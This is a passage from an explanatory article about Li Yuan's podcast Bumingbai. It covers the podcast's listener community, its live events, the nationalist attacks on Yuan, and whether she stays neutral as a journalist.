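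Some listeners also use the podcast to recognise each other. The investigative reporter Jiang Xue once met a Chinese stranger in a New York museum, and neither knew what to say until one asked whether the other listened to Bumingbai. Yuan told this story on New Year's Day and compared the podcast's name to a password. She had also met two women who got to know each other because they both listened, and who later married.

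The live events are meant to bring such people together. The Amsterdam recording was Bumingbai's first in Europe. On 18 September 2025, a Bumingbai Festival in Washington showed Nanfu Wang's documentary *Hooligan Sparrow*, and Yuan interviewed the writer Jianying Zha in front of an audience. China Heritage's *The Other China* has a translation of their conversation.

### Is she still neutral?

Nationalists explain the podcast by calling Yuan an anti-China force. The day before she spoke to Goldkorn in December 2022, she read one of their attacks on the website Guancha. She laughed because the blogger had got all his facts wrong, and suggested that her attackers find a better writer and a fact-checker. Goldkorn added that the blogger lived in New York. Her name also regularly appeared on misogynist lists of Asian journalists whom nationalists considered race traitors. Yuan thought she coped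 better than most of the women they attacked because she was older.

Her clear sympathy for the protesters raises a more serious question about her position as a journalist. When Goldkorn asked what she was hopeful for, she replied that she was a journalist and did not really want to discuss it. She told him instead that the protesters hoped for a government with less power over their daily lives. But she also said that she had cried over videos of the protests, and that she and her friends had believed there was no hope of China becoming even "a little bit free".

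By 2025 she was encouraging people to act. At the end of the Amsterdam event she told the audience, many of whom had left China during the pandemic, that leaving had been a form of action, and that showing films, knitting or making dumplings together could be too. She said people gained strength by doing things and lost it by brooding. She also asked those who could afford it to donate to Johnson's online archive of unofficial Chinese history.

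This is very different from telling people what to demand or whom to support. Few governments would worry about a knitting circle, but Beijing worries about independent groups, so Yuan is taking a side in a conflict she also reports on. As a columnist, she has more freedom to hold opinions than a news reporter does. Her refusal to state her hopes in 2022 looks more like professional habit than detachment.

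Whether people who support the Party get a fair hearing matters more for her listeners. Officials are unlikely to appear on a podcast that their government blocks, but supporters' views do come up. In Washington, Zha described an aunt whose family had suffered terribly in the Cultural Revolution. In 2019, after watching Chinese state media's coverage of the Hong Kong protests, the aunt told Zha that Deng Xiaoping had been right to crush the Tiananmen protests, because otherwise the country would have missed its chance to grow rich. Yuan said that such views were widely held, and Zha called them nearly universal. Some of Zha's old school friends, who had lost their jobs at state companies, wanted Xi to stay in power to continue his campaign against corruption. When Yuan asked what the campaign had to do with any of them, Zha replied that they remembered how bad corruption had been before Xi.
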